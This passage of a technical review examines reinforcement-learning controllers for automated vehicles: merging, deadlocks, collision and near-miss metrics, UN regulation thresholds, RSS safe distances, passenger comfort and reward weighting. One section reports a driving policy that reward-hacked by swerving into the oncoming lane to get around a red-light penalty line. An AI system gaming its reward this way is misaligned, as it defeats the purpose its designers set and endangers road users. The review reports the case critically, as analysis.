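Under this driver model, stopping makes it harder to merge. The model assumes constant speed, so a car that has stopped short of the merge point is predicted never to arrive, and even the most cooperative driver ignores it. Real drivers do sometimes wave in a stopped car, and Bouton and colleagues acknowledge that their formula may not match human behaviour precisely. The car estimates drivers' willingness to yield using the same formula that moves the simulated drivers, so its estimates would be less reliable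 on a real road. Misjudging that willingness is also more dangerous at highway speed than in a dining hall.

### Cars that trained against copies of themselves

Sisask and colleagues, at the University of Tartu in Estonia, studied policies that had ample opportunity to learn cooperation, training them by self-play on a map of Tartu with 436 km of lanes. Each episode placed 32 vehicles, a tenth of them parked, in an area 200 m square. Each copy of the policy received its own random reward weights, so some put avoiding collisions above almost all else and others largely ignored them. The better of the two networks they trained drove the equivalent of 57 years. The results apply only partly to CAVs on highways because the cars drove in a city and exchanged no messages.

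Sisask and colleagues traced the 17% of CARLA scenarios in which the cars got blocked to two situations. In the first, the car pulls out to pass a vehicle while another comes towards it. Both brake in time, but then neither does anything to resolve the situation. The other vehicle was one of CARLA's own, not a copy of the policy, so what the policy had learned about how its copies react might not have helped.

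The test settings may have made such standoffs more likely. Sisask and colleagues set every reward weight to its maximum, which made the car as averse to collisions as any driver in training. The car lost 1.5 points for a collision at 5 m/s, but earned only 0.0025 points a second for driving on, plus 0.25 for each waypoint reached. In training, a cautious car would often have met a more aggressive one that went first.

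Two identical cars can block each other when each sees a mirror image of the other's situation, because nothing determines which should go first. If each car independently moves off with probability p at every decision, the probability that exactly one moves is 2p(1 − p), which is never more than a half. If the policy always takes its most likely action, both cars make the same choice, so this probability is zero and they can wait indefinitely. Two CAVs could agree on which goes first by exchanging a message, but a CAV and a human driver need a convention.

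The policy did not learn the convention of right of way. Sisask and colleagues built 63 scenarios in which a vehicle on a main road and one on a side road with a stop line would collide if neither slowed down. No vehicles collided, but in 59% of cases the main-road car gave way to the side-road car. Hiding the stop lines changed the result in only one scenario. This behavior can work between cars running the same policy, but a human driver on the side road would expect the main-road car to go first, and both might stop.

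In the second situation, the car stopped halfway through a tight turn, even though it had room to finish. Sisask and colleagues suspect that such turns were unfamiliar to the policy because they had not trained it on CARLA's maps. Gigaflow, the earlier self-play system they tried to reproduce, was trained on those maps and had no blocked cars in the same tests, so self-play does not make blocking inevitable.

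When a car abandons its turn because of stopped vehicles, the scenario counts as off route (45% of scenarios) rather than blocked (17%), so the 17% probably understates how often other vehicles kept the cars from getting through.

Continuing the stalled lane changes would not have been a good solution, because three of the better network's 15 collisions with vehicles happened while it was passing in the oncoming lane.

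The policy sometimes failed to wait at red lights. In training, a red light was a line across the entry lane, with a penalty for crossing it. The line did not extend across the oncoming lane, so the car could avoid the penalty by swerving into that lane and driving around the line. Sisask and colleagues call this *reward hacking*, which means earning reward in a way that defeats its purpose. They checked 110 red-light violations by hand and estimated that 16% were of this kind. Most of the rest occurred when the light changed after the car had crossed the line, which CARLA counts as a violation but the training did not. Sisask and colleagues suggest an extra penalty for driving through a junction on red. They also consider the policy's collision and off-road rates too high for real roads.

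### Getting out of a stall and back into it

A separate module could get a stalled car moving again. Fatima and colleagues tested this in CARLA with a policy that steered from a camera image at a target speed of 22 km/h. The policy's original training had penalised a prolonged stall and a collision equally, at 10 points each, but it still stalled between 27% and 67% of the time. Despite stalling this often, it had about one collision per episode.

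The recovery module takes over after a stall, a collision or a departure from the road. When the car is almost stationary, the module tries three reverse and three forward manoeuvres in turn. It hands control back once the car exceeds 5 km/h or after 30 steps. Each number below is an average over 20 episodes.

| | Straight road | Roundabout | T-junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Time stalled** | | | |
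| Policy alone | 26.9% | 36.4% | 67.5% |
| Policy with recovery module | 40.4% | 23.8% | 59.0% |
| Retrained policy with module | 39.6% | 24.8% | 32.5% |
| **Distance driven** | | | |
| Policy alone | 36.1 m | 30.5 m | 16.2 m |
| Policy with recovery module | 22.3 m | 33.0 m | 9.5 m |
| Retrained policy with module | 38.8 m | 47.7 m | 23.7 m |

On the straight road, the original policy performed worse with the module. The module moved the car to a new position, but the policy then repeated the actions that had stalled it, so the car repeatedly stalled and recovered. The policy had been trained without the module and had not learned what to do after a recovery.

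Fatima and colleagues then retrained the policy with the module switched on. During each recovery, the policy earned extra reward for actions with a low probability of failure, estimated using a model fitted to driving logs. The retrained car drove further in all three settings and stalled about half as much at the T-junction. It needed no rescue in 9 of the 20 roundabout episodes. On the straight road, it still stalled more than the original policy without a module.

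However, collisions increased by 155% to 607% compared with the original policy alone. On the roundabout, the average rose from 0.75 to about 5.3 collisions per episode, in less than 50 m of driving. Fatima and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to the recovery manoeuvres and consider the collision counts too high for safe deployment. Retraining did not significantly change the number of collisions when the module was present in both cases, which supports their explanation.

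### Looking for the lane change inside the network

When a car stalls in a simulator, you cannot tell from the stall alone whether the policy failed to plan a lane change or planned one and did not carry it out. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) used linear probes, simple classifiers that read information from a network's internal activity, to estimate where the car and its neighbours would be one to four seconds later. Judged from its driving alone, the RL policy they examined looked excellent, covering about 99% of the distance to its goal on unfamiliar scenes.

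Jeon and colleagues then edited the network's internal representation of a neighbouring car, for example to place it in the controlled car's path, and checked whether the decoded plan changed appropriately. When the right response was to change route, the RL policy's plan changed in 12 of 21 cases, compared with 20 of 23 for a policy trained to copy recorded human drivers. They conclude from the failures that RL policies "have difficulty changing lanes".

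This evidence concerns decoded plans rather than lane changes on a road, and the samples are small. The probes also divide the road into squares 12.5 m wide, several times the width of a lane, so they might miss a plan to move over by one lane. But the same grid picked up most of the other policy's route changes, so its coarseness probably does not explain the whole difference.

Jeon and colleagues also removed other vehicles at random. With no other traffic, the policies left the road more often, probably because the training scenes seldom showed an empty road. Before collisions, the probes' signal for the vehicle about to be involved became strong only in the last ten steps, or about one second. The RL policy crashed too rarely to analyze in detail, but it showed the same pattern. One second is too short to avoid most crashes, and much too short to slow down, signal and see whether another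 driver will make room.

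## Collisions and near misses in merging

Some papers on merging report the collision rate as the share of cars that crash, and others as the share of episodes with a crash. Papers also differ in how they treat wrecked cars, so their collision rates cannot be compared directly.

### One driving record, several collision rates

Suppose a tester runs 100 merging episodes, each with five CAVs and five human-driven cars, and every car drives half a kilometre. In five episodes, a CAV hits a human-driven car. The collision rate is 5% per episode, 1% per vehicle (ten of 1,000 cars crashed), 1% per CAV (five of 500), and one collision per 100 vehicle-kilometres.

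The gap between per-episode and per-vehicle collision rates widens with the number of cars. At a 60% penetration rate, 2.5% of the CAVs under PALCAS crashed, and about 220 CAVs shared the highway at any one time. If each crashed independently, more than 99% of runs would have at least one collision.

The collision rate also depends on what the simulator does after a crash. Ibork and colleagues remove the wrecked cars, so other cars can't hit them. *Deep Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Mixed Traffic* (Chen, Hajidavalloo and colleagues, 2021) ends the run at the first crash. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Lane Changing of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2021) does the same for lane changes on an open highway. When a run ends at the first crash, it contains at most one collision, even if others would have followed,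 and cars that had not yet merged go untested.

Counting collisions per kilometre corrects for runs that end early, but a tester could add 10 km of quiet highway to every run and divide the rate by 20 without making any merge safer. Counting collisions per attempted merge would avoid this.

### Which collisions count against the car

All these rates include collisions that the CAV could not have avoided, such as when a human driver swerves into the side of a CAV driving steadily in the through lane. Regulators need to separate these from avoidable collisions because they have to decide which crashes should stop a car from going on sale.

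The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) prohibits approved automated lane keeping systems from causing collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". These systems drive a car at up to 130 km/h on roads with a central barrier and no pedestrians or cyclists. The regulation first took effect in January 2021, and the United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties to it.

For a slower vehicle that cuts in, the regulation sets a threshold for the time-to-collision (TTC). The system must avoid the crash if, when the intruder's front wheel is 0.3 m over the lane marking,

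$$\text{TTC} > \frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2 \times 6\ \text{m/s}^2} + 0.35\ \text{s}$$

where $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the difference in speed. The intruder must also hold its speed, and its sideways movement must have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. Suppose the automated car drives at 30 m/s and the intruder at 20 m/s. The limit is 10/12 + 0.35 = 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 m. That is the distance the car needs if it keeps closing for 0.35 seconds (3.5 m) and then brakes at 6 m/s² until the speeds match (8.3 m).

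An annex offers two models of a "competent and careful" human driver as guidance on which crashes are preventable. The driver in the first model can only brake. This driver notices the intruding vehicle once it is more than 0.375 m off the centre of its lane, takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and then reaches a deceleration of 7.6 m/s² within 0.6 seconds. In the same example, the gap shrinks by 11.5 m during the two delays and by about 9.5 m during braking. If the gap was less than about 21 m when the intruding vehicle began to drift across, this driver crashes, and the collision counts as unpreventable. The driver in the second model anticipates, braking gently at up to 4 m/s² when a gap starts to look short and at up to 6 m/s² when it becomes critical.

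These models are useful benchmarks only if they behave like careful human drivers. *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* replayed 38 real near-crashes, all cut-ins, with each model in the driver's place. One model generally braked later than the human drivers had, and it crashed in three cases where they had not. A regulator who relied on that model would excuse an automated car for crashes that ordinary drivers avoided.

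In a merge, the CAV from the ramp is usually the one cutting in. When a system changes lanes, the regulation generally requires that an approaching car not have to brake harder than 3 m/s² and that the gap never shrink below the distance the lane-changing car covers in one second. A car that moves over at 25 m/s in front of one doing 30 m/s therefore needs a gap of about 31 m, made up of the 25 m it covers in a second, 2 m lost during a 0.4-second delay and about 4 m lost while the other driver brakes. MOBIL's typical braking limit of 4 m/s² is looser. A policy could break the 3 m/s² limit at every merge and still have no collisions.

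UN News (2026) reported in June that new global regulations require cars that drive themselves without a human on standby to match or exceed a competent human driver. The United Nations (2026) received the draft, numbered 185, on 28 July. It counts as adopted unless countries block it within six months of the notice, so it cannot take effect before late January 2027. The definition of a competent driver remains partly open. The UK's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) proposes that manufacturers explain how they apply the standard, either with a reference driver like those in Regulation 157 or by judging the car's behaviour. Under that proposal, two manufacturers might classify the same merging crash differently.

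### Time-to-collision

Crashes are rare, so testers can learn more from counting near misses. Neither Ibork and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues report such a count, so a merge that cleared the next car by 1 m looks the same in their results as one that cleared it by 50 m.

TTC is the most common way to define a near miss:

$$\text{TTC} = \frac{\text{gap}}{\text{speed of rear car} - \text{speed of front car}}$$

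If a car enters the lane at 25 m/s, 20 m in front of one doing 30 m/s, the gap shrinks by 5 m every second and the time to collision (TTC) is four seconds. If it enters at 20 m/s, the TTC is two seconds. The gap runs from the front bumper of the rear car to the rear bumper of the front car, so Ibork and colleagues subtract the front car's length. Without this subtraction, a 5 m front car would raise the TTC in the first example to five seconds.

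The number of near misses also depends on the TTC threshold. PALCAS uses 1.5 seconds and the first driver model in Regulation 157 uses two, so a merge with a TTC of 1.8 seconds is dangerous only under the regulation's threshold.

When two vehicles travel at the same speed, the time-to-collision (TTC) is infinite however short the gap, so it does not identify the danger of a 2 m gap that becomes unsafe as soon as the front driver brakes.

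### The safe distance and its assumptions

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues published in 2017, covers that case. It gives the gap that a car needs if the car in front suddenly brakes as hard as it can. In the form that Ibork and colleagues use,

$$d_{\min} = \left[\, v\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v+\rho a)^2}{2\,b_{\text{rear}}} - \frac{v_{\text{front}}^2}{2\,b_{\text{front}}} \right]_+$$

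The rear car drives at speed v and takes time ρ to respond before it brakes. The first two terms are the distance it covers during that time in the worst case, when it is still accelerating at rate a. The third term is the distance it then needs to stop, braking at $b_{\text{rear}}$. The fourth is the distance the front car needs to stop, braking at $b_{\text{front}}$. The plus sign means a negative result counts as zero.

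PALCAS sets ρ to 0.2 seconds, a to 2.6 m/s² and both braking rates to 4.5 m/s². With both cars at 30 m/s, the rear car covers 6 m before it brakes and another 103.5 m before it stops, while the front car stops in 100 m. The safe gap is therefore about 10 m, which the rear car covers in a third of a second. Other assumptions give very different gaps at the same speed:

| Response time | Rear car brakes at | Front car brakes at | Safe gap at 30 m/s |
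|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 4.5 m/s² | 4.5 m/s² | 10 m |
| 0.2 s | 4.5 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 53 m |
| 1 s | 4.5 m/s² | 4.5 m/s² | 49 m |
| 1 s | 4.5 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 93 m |

When both cars brake equally hard, their stopping distances almost cancel, and the required gap depends almost entirely on the response time. If the front car can stop in 56 m but the rear car needs more than 100 m, the gap must already cover the difference. A claim that a car "keeps the RSS distance" therefore means little without the assumed response time and braking rates.

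The PALCAS values may suit a simulation whose cars brake at 4.5 m/s², but they are optimistic for a road. In Regulation 157, the first driver model has a careful driver reach 7.6 m/s², and the second assumes that the other vehicle can brake at 7 m/s². The PALCAS response time is also short. A roadside unit computes its decisions within 0.1 seconds in 90% of cases and takes longer in the rest. When it takes 0.1 seconds, about 0.1 seconds remain for the radio link and the brakes. At 60 km/h, the PALCAS values give a safe gap of 5.3 m, while the regulation requires an automated lane keeping system to leave 26.7 m.

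The values assumed in the safe-distance formula also affect what the policy learns. PALCAS includes the safe distance in its reward and penalizes a car by the fraction by which its gap falls short. At 30 m/s with a 20 m gap, the penalty is zero. If the formula assumed that the front car brakes at 8 m/s², the penalty would be 0.62 at every step, and training would push the car to drop back.

### Merging with a priority-based supervisor

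Chen and colleagues wrote in 2021 that they knew of no earlier work in which several CAVs learned together to merge from a ramp in mixed traffic. They used a 520 m road with a 100 m merging lane, and IDM and MOBIL drivers with 5% random noise, as Teng and colleagues later did. CAVs and human-driven cars start on both the ramp and the single through lane at 25 to 27 m/s. Every 0.2 seconds, each CAV chooses among the same five actions as Yan and colleagues' controller, based on the positions and speeds of the nearest five vehicles within 150 m. All CAVs run the same network. Each car's reward is averaged with those of its neighbours, so a car on the through lane benefits from letting a ramp car in.

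They trained the policy for about 20,000 episodes, starting the densest traffic from policies that had already learned in lighter traffic. They then added a supervisor, a type of safety shield, which checks the cars' choices one after another:

1. It ranks the CAVs by urgency. Cars on the ramp come before cars on the through lane, and a car ranks higher the closer it is to the end of the ramp and the closer it follows the car in front.
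2. It takes the highest-ranked car and predicts the paths of that car and its neighbours for the next few steps. Human-driven cars follow IDM and MOBIL in the prediction, and lower-ranked CAVs repeat their last action.
3. If two predicted paths come too close, it replaces the car's action with the one that keeps the largest minimum distance.
4. It fixes that car's path and moves on to the next car in the ranking.

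Because the supervisor checks the cars in order, it evaluates at most 30 choices for six CAVs with five actions each, instead of all 15,625 joint choices. In the densest traffic, it took about 28 milliseconds per decision when predicting eight steps ahead.

The collision rates below come from tests after training, with 30 runs for each of three random seeds.

| Prediction | Easy: 2–6 cars | Medium: 4–8 cars | Hard: 7–11 cars |
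|---|---|---|---|
| No supervisor | 0% | 7% | 16% |
| 0.6 s (3 steps) | 0% | 3% | 14% |
| 1.2 s (6 steps) | 0% | 1% | 3% |
| 1.4–1.8 s (7–9 steps) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2.0 s (10 steps) | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| 2.8 s (14 steps) | 0% | 1% | 5% |

A supervisor that predicts 0.6 seconds ahead often detects a conflict only when every remaining action leads to a crash. Predicting 2.8 seconds ahead works less well than predicting 1.6 seconds ahead because random noise in the human drivers' movements adds up, so the supervisor reacts to conflicts that will not happen and misses others. Vehicles with the 1.6-second supervisor were also slightly faster in hard traffic, averaging 22.7 m/s compared with 21.7 m/s without a supervisor.

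Chen and colleagues do not define the denominator of their collision rate. Each run stops at its first crash, so the rate is most likely the share of runs that end in a collision. In that case, part of the rise from medium to hard traffic comes from having more cars. With an average of six cars per run in medium traffic and nine in hard traffic, the rates of 7% and 16% correspond to about 1.2 and 1.8 collisions per 100 cars. That is a rise of about one half, whereas the rates in the table more than double. A rate of 0% would mean no crashes in about 90 runs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

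The supervisor predicts the other drivers with the same formulas that move them in the simulation, an advantage that the planner of Hoel and colleagues also had. Its good results at prediction lengths of 1.4 to 1.8 seconds depend on this. On a real road, any prediction long enough to act on might be too long to trust. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that MOBIL drivers ignore the end of the lane, so human-driven cars on the ramp sometimes hold up the traffic behind them unnecessarily.

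The supervisor also accounts for most of the paper's lead over rival methods. In hard traffic, three other learning methods had collision rates of 18%, 34% and 52%, and a conventional planner that uses a traffic model to optimise its path had a rate of 40%. The proposed policy had no collisions with its supervisor but a rate of 16% without it, close to the best rival's 18%. The paper does not report how the rival learning methods perform with the same supervisor.

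### What raises the collision rate across a whole network

The merging tests involve at most 11 cars on one short road. *Analyzing Collision Rates in Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, December 2025) examines collisions among thousands of vehicles in a simulated city network with 14 junctions. Some junctions had traffic lights with fixed timings. At the others, automated cars within 30 m of the junction used a learned policy to decide whether to go or stop, with rewards for reducing delay and penalties for collisions. Everywhere else, they followed IDM, as did the human-driven cars.

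Fan's collision rate is the number of vehicles in at least one collision divided by the number that departed, including human-driven ones. Each setting ran 100 times for 1,000 seconds. The table shows results averaged over four shares of automated cars, from 20% to 80%.

| Junctions with traffic lights | 2 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 6 of 14 | 8 of 14 | 10 of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,897 vehicles | 0.9% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.8% | 2.5% |
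| 5,911 vehicles | 0.5% | 0.9% | 1.1% | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| 7,897 vehicles, no left turns | 0.5% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 1.8% | 1.3% |

The share of automated cars mattered most. In the heavier traffic, the collision rate averaged over the five layouts fell from 2.2% when 20% of the cars were automated to 0.8% when 80% were. Collisions were also rarer when the learned policy replaced traffic lights at more junctions.

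Removing a quarter of the vehicles lowered the average crash rate per vehicle by a quarter, so the number of vehicles that crashed fell by about 44%. This is roughly what we would expect if collisions increase in proportion to the number of pairs of cars that meet, which grows with the square of the traffic. If merging behaves the same way, even a per-vehicle crash rate measured on a quiet ramp will be too low for a busy one.

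Replacing left turns with straight movements is a standard way to prevent crashes, since a left-turning car crosses oncoming traffic. It lowered the rate in four of the five layouts, but the rate rose from 1.0% to 1.7% in the layout with lights at four junctions. Fan suggests that the effect depends on the network's layout.

These are averages without any measure of spread, and the individual results vary erratically. With lights at six junctions, the rate went from 1.5% to 2.0% and then to 0.6% as the share of automated cars rose from 20% to 40% and 60%. The rates are also implausibly high for a real city, where far fewer than one vehicle in 100 crashes within 17 minutes. IDM has no term for crossing traffic, which may be why the simulated junctions are so dangerous. If so, part of the learned policy's benefit may come from replacing simulated drivers who are much worse at junctions than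 people are.

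## Comfort and the weighing of goals in the reward

A car can merge without a crash or a near miss and still give its passengers a rough ride or force the driver behind to brake hard. A smooth merge takes more time and road than an abrupt one, so a controller trained for comfort gives up some speed and perhaps some chances to merge. Developers set this trade-off when they write the reward.

### How the studies measure comfort

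Acceleration is the most common measure of comfort. PALCAS has a comfort limit of 1.47 m/s². *Z-Merge* (Ibork, Won and Das, 2025) uses the same limit for an earlier ramp-merging controller and calls accelerations up to 2.12 m/s² acceptable.

Jerk distinguishes a gradual stop from a jolt. A car that goes from steady speed to braking at 2 m/s² has a jerk of 2 m/s³ if the change takes one second, and 10 m/s³ if it takes a fifth of a second. Published limits on jerk differ widely. *Safe, Efficient, and Comfortable Autonomous Driving Based on Cooperative Vehicle Infrastructure System* recommends no more than 2.94 m/s³, while *Impact analysis of cooperative perception on the performance of automated driving* associates comfort with less than 1 m/s³. *Standards for passenger comfort in automated vehicles* (de Winkel, Irmak and colleagues, 2023) reports that an ISO norm for adaptive cruise control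 allows between 2.5 and 5 m/s³ depending on speed, but that the norm gives no empirical grounds for these values.

Other studies count events. *Multi-Agent Decision-Making Modes in Uncertain Interactive Traffic Scenarios* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022) counts how often any vehicle in a run brakes at 4.5 m/s² or harder. In *A DRL-based Multiagent Cooperative Control Framework for CAV Networks* (2020), the only comfort term in the reward is a penalty for changing lanes.

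### How passengers rate these limits

De Winkel and colleagues tested 23 university staff and students in the front half of a car mounted on a moving platform. With their eyes closed, the participants felt 136 short pushes forwards, backwards and sideways, with peak accelerations of 0.4 to 2 m/s² and peak jerks of up to 15 m/s³. They gave each push a number for discomfort and afterwards matched their numbers to seven words. For forward pushes, the typical limits were:

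| Excellent | Very good | Good | So-so | Bad | Very bad | Terrible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 0.28 m/s² | 0.56 | 0.89 | 1.23 | 1.89 | 2.12 | above 2.12 |

An acceleration of 1.47 m/s² is therefore "bad" on this scale. De Winkel and colleagues trace that figure to Hoberock's 1976 survey of public transport, where it is the upper end of the range passengers would probably accept. *Z-Merge* cites De Winkel and colleagues when it calls 2.12 m/s² acceptable, but on their scale that value is the border between "very bad" and "terrible". *SAINT-ACC* (2021) also cites Hoberock's survey, but for a comfort limit of 2 to 3 m/s². Gao and colleagues only count braking as hard from a threshold more than twice the "terrible" limit, so a car that brakes at 3 m/s² in every merge would have a perfect score on their measure.

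Sideways acceleration felt worse, and its "so-so" limit is about 0.98 m/s². If the sideways acceleration follows a sine curve, moving over by 3.75 m in T seconds requires a peak of 2π × 3.75/T² m/s². That is 5.9 m/s² for a lane change in the two seconds PALCAS allows, and 0.94 m/s² for one in five seconds. A lane change that passengers can tolerate therefore takes about five seconds, so a controller has to start it earlier.

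Jerk affected comfort much less than the limits suggest. On the seven-step scale, an extra 1 m/s² of peak acceleration made a forward push about 2.3 steps worse, while an extra 1 m/s³ of peak jerk made it 0.05 steps better, probably because a push with more jerk ends sooner at the same peak acceleration. However, six of the 23 participants found higher jerk less comfortable. De Winkel and colleagues did not test the abrupt onset of emergency braking and do not rule out that strong jerks make a ride worse. The participants also could not see the pushes coming, and passengers with a view of the road might tolerate more.

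These results make some reported gains hard to interpret. Tayab, Li and colleagues report in *A Multi-Objective Adaptive Car-Following Framework for Autonomous Connected Vehicles* that their learned controller had an average jerk of 0.12 m/s³, against 0.34 m/s³ for human drivers. Both values are far below every limit above, so passengers might not notice the difference.

### Whose comfort counts

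A controller can keep its own passengers comfortable while making the ride worse for people in other cars. A ramp car that merges at a steady 20 m/s in front of a car doing 25 m/s has no acceleration or jerk, but the driver behind has to brake. *Autonomous vehicle decision and control through reinforcement learning with traffic flow randomization* (2024) therefore includes the following vehicle's braking in its merging reward. The same problem can arise with cooperative cars. In *SAINT-ACC*, equipped cars opened gaps for merging traffic, and the paper suggests that unequipped cars behind them had to slow down significantly, which made the ride less comfortable. The ride was much smoother when most vehicles had the system.

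If the reward covers several vehicles, the developer also has to choose how to combine their jerk values. *Comparative Study of Cooperative Platoon Merging Control Based on Reinforcement Learning* tests both the mean jerk of all vehicles and the largest jerk of any one. If nine cars have a jerk of 0.2 m/s³ and a tenth has 6 m/s³, the mean is 0.78 m/s³. That mean is better than if all ten cars had a jerk of 1 m/s³, but the largest jerk is six times as high.

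### Comfort in cooperative lane changes

In *Cooperative lane-changing in mixed traffic*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2024) trained a policy to move a car into a 30 m gap between two vehicles travelling at 15 m/s. If either of those vehicles is a CAV, the policy controls its acceleration too. Human drivers follow the policy's advice half the time. The comfort penalty sums jerk and sudden changes of heading.

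| Vehicle ahead of the gap | Vehicle behind the gap | Time for the lane change | Crash rate | Comfort penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAV | CAV | 3.6 s | 0.4% | 21.3 |
| CAV | Human | 3.3 s | 5.9% | 31.6 |
| Human | CAV | 3.1 s | 4.9% | 30.5 |
| Human | Human | 2.6 s | 6.9% | 31.6 |

With two CAVs around the gap, the comfort penalty is about a third lower than in the other cases. Yao and colleagues report this in the abstract as an 8% to 9% improvement because they convert each penalty to its share of the four-case total and then subtract the shares.

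One CAV beside the gap barely improves comfort compared with none. If CAVs were spread randomly through the traffic, both vehicles beside the gap would be CAVs in only 4% of cases at a penetration rate of 20%, and in 36% at a rate of 60%. Most of the comfort benefit would therefore come late in the transition to CAVs.

Comfort and safety also moved in opposite directions when the gap size changed. Lane changes with a 20 m gap took longest and were the most comfortable, but had the highest crash rates. Those with a 40 m gap were quicker and safer but less comfortable.

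Comfort depends on the learning algorithm as well as the reward. In a follow-up, *Performance Comparison of Deep RL Algorithms for Mixed Traffic Cooperative Lane-Changing*, Yao, Hou and colleagues (2024) trained four algorithms on the same reward. They scaled the comfort results so that the best algorithm scored 1 and the worst 0. PPO scored 1, SAC 0.39 and DDPG 0. SAC's comfort score means little, however, because unlike DDPG it never learned to avoid crashes.

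### How four goals become one number

With one term for each goal, the weighted sum that serves as the reward is

$$r = w_{\text{task}}\,r_{\text{task}} + w_{\text{speed}}\,r_{\text{speed}} + w_{\text{comfort}}\,r_{\text{comfort}} + w_{\text{safety}}\,r_{\text{safety}}$$

The reward weights determine how much a loss on one goal counts against a gain on another. *Enhancing System-Level Safety in Mixed-Autonomy Platoon via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) leaves them to the manufacturer or operator, which sets them to suit its own preferences, without input from other road users.

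The Delft reward deducts 100,000 points for a crash and, at each 0.1-second step, 20 points for every 1 m/s³ of jerk. It adds 960 points for each metre of progress. The penalty for a crash therefore equals the penalty for riding about eight minutes with a jerk of 1 m/s³. It also cancels the reward for about 104 m of progress, which the car covers in seven seconds.

When Yao and colleagues halved the crash penalty to 50,000, training did not converge and the crash rate rose from 2.4% to 43%. With a penalty of 10,000, the crash rate was 90%. The progress term in the reward may explain this. A 3.6-second lane change at 15 m/s covers 54 m and earns about 52,000 points, so a car that crashed at the very end would still gain slightly more than the 50,000 it lost.

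Changing the comfort weights had milder effects. Raising them by half led to drawn-out lane changes and a crash rate of 5.0%, while halving them led to a crash rate of 4.2%. But a comfort term does smooth the ride. In the lane-changing study by Zhou and colleagues, adding one cut the average deviation in acceleration from 0.582 to 0.237 m/s².

### Four weightings on a highway with two exits

Gao and colleagues made the weights themselves the subject of their 2022 study. Their simulated highway has three lanes and two exits, and 15 CAVs have to leave at the second exit, 350 m from the start. Ten of the human-driven cars start in the middle lane and move right whenever no car is within 10 m in the next lane, which makes the approach to that exit unpredictable. The reward has four parts:

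| Weighting | Task | Speed | Comfort | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Aggressive | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

Each part of the reward function contains rewards and penalties, which Gao and colleagues weighted either 60:40 or 40:60. For comfort, each vehicle whose acceleration is between −2 and 2 m/s² adds about 20 points, and each vehicle that brakes at 4.5 m/s² or harder subtracts 2,000.

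They trained each of the four combinations with basic deep Q-learning and with an improved version that uses rewards from three steps instead of one. The last column shows how many of the ten unpredictable human drivers left at the second exit.

| Weighting | Algorithm | CAV collisions | Hard braking per run | CAVs at the exit | Human drivers at the exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative, more penalty | Basic | 0.45% | 1.7 | 98.7% | 60.7% |
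| | Improved | 0% | 1.9 | 99.6% | 71.7% |
| Conservative, more reward | Basic | 1.11% | 2.5 | 100% | 85.7% |
| | Improved | 0.45% | 2.3 | 100% | 83.0% |
| Aggressive, more penalty | Basic | 1.11% | 3.1 | 99.1% | 76.3% |
| | Improved | 0.67% | 1.9 | 100% | 81.3% |
| Aggressive, more reward | Basic | 1.33% | 3.6 | 100% | 93.0% |
| | Improved | 0.22% | 2.5 | 100% | 93.7% |

Gao and colleagues conclude that the aggressive weighting with more reward has the highest collision rate. It does with the basic algorithm, but with the improved one it has the second-lowest. The collision rates are consistent with 30 test runs of 15 CAVs each, in which case 0.22% would be one collision and 1.33% would be six, so the differences could easily be due to chance. The effect on the human drivers is clearer, since more of them reached the exit under weightings with more reward.

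Four more extreme runs in the paper's appendix show the trade-off more clearly. The appendix lists up to 15 arrivals for the human drivers, but there are only ten human drivers and 15 CAVs, so the last two columns are probably swapped. The table below switches them back and gives the number of collisions in each run.

| Task / speed / comfort / safety | Rewards : penalties | Collisions | Hard braking | CAVs at the exit (of 15) | Human drivers at the exit (of 10) |
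|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 / 0.1 / 0.2 / 0.6 | 60:40 | 0.03 | 2.0 | 11.0 | 3.7 |
| 0.4 / 0.4 / 0.05 / 0.15 | 60:40 | 1.37 | 7.8 | 15 | 9.7 |
| 0.25 / 0.35 / 0.15 / 0.25 | 75:25 | 0.33 | 4.4 | 15 | 9.6 |
| 0.2 / 0.2 / 0.25 / 0.35 | 70:30 | 0.23 | 2.8 | 15 | 8.9 |

With a safety weight of 0.6, about a quarter of the CAVs missed their exit. When task and speed were weighted heavily instead, every CAV reached its exit, but there was more than one collision per run.

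The names of the weights are misleading here, because the collision penalty of 60,000 belongs to the task part of the reward, and the safety part covers only the time gaps to other vehicles. The run with a safety weight of 0.6 therefore had a quarter of the collision penalty of the run with a task weight of 0.4. It still had far fewer collisions, probably because it put more weight on time gaps and less on speed.

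### How much crash risk a reward accepts

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) proposes checking a reward before any training. It reviews 19 papers on RL for driving and examines ten in detail. One check compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway through its trip with a car that never leaves its parking space. People would agree that staying parked is better, but seven of the nine rewards that allowed the comparison gave the crash the higher score.

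The reward in *Z-Merge* has a similar problem, at least as printed. It subtracts 1 point for a collision, before scaling, and 12/D points when the car is D metres from a vehicle in its target lane, with D at most 12. At 6 m the penalty is 2 points, so one step of driving too close is penalized more than a crash.

A second check asks how likely a crash must be before the reward favours giving up. Suppose a reward of the kind that Yin, Kasmi and Farhi (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Control of CAV Platoon Joining Maneuvers in Mixed Traffic*, use to train cars to join a line of CAVs gives +100 for success, −50 for failure and −10,000 for a collision. If an attempt ends in a crash with probability p and otherwise succeeds, and we ignore discounting and smaller penalties, trying is better than giving up when

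$$100(1-p) - 10{,}000\,p > -50, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p < \frac{150}{10{,}100} \approx 1.5\%$$

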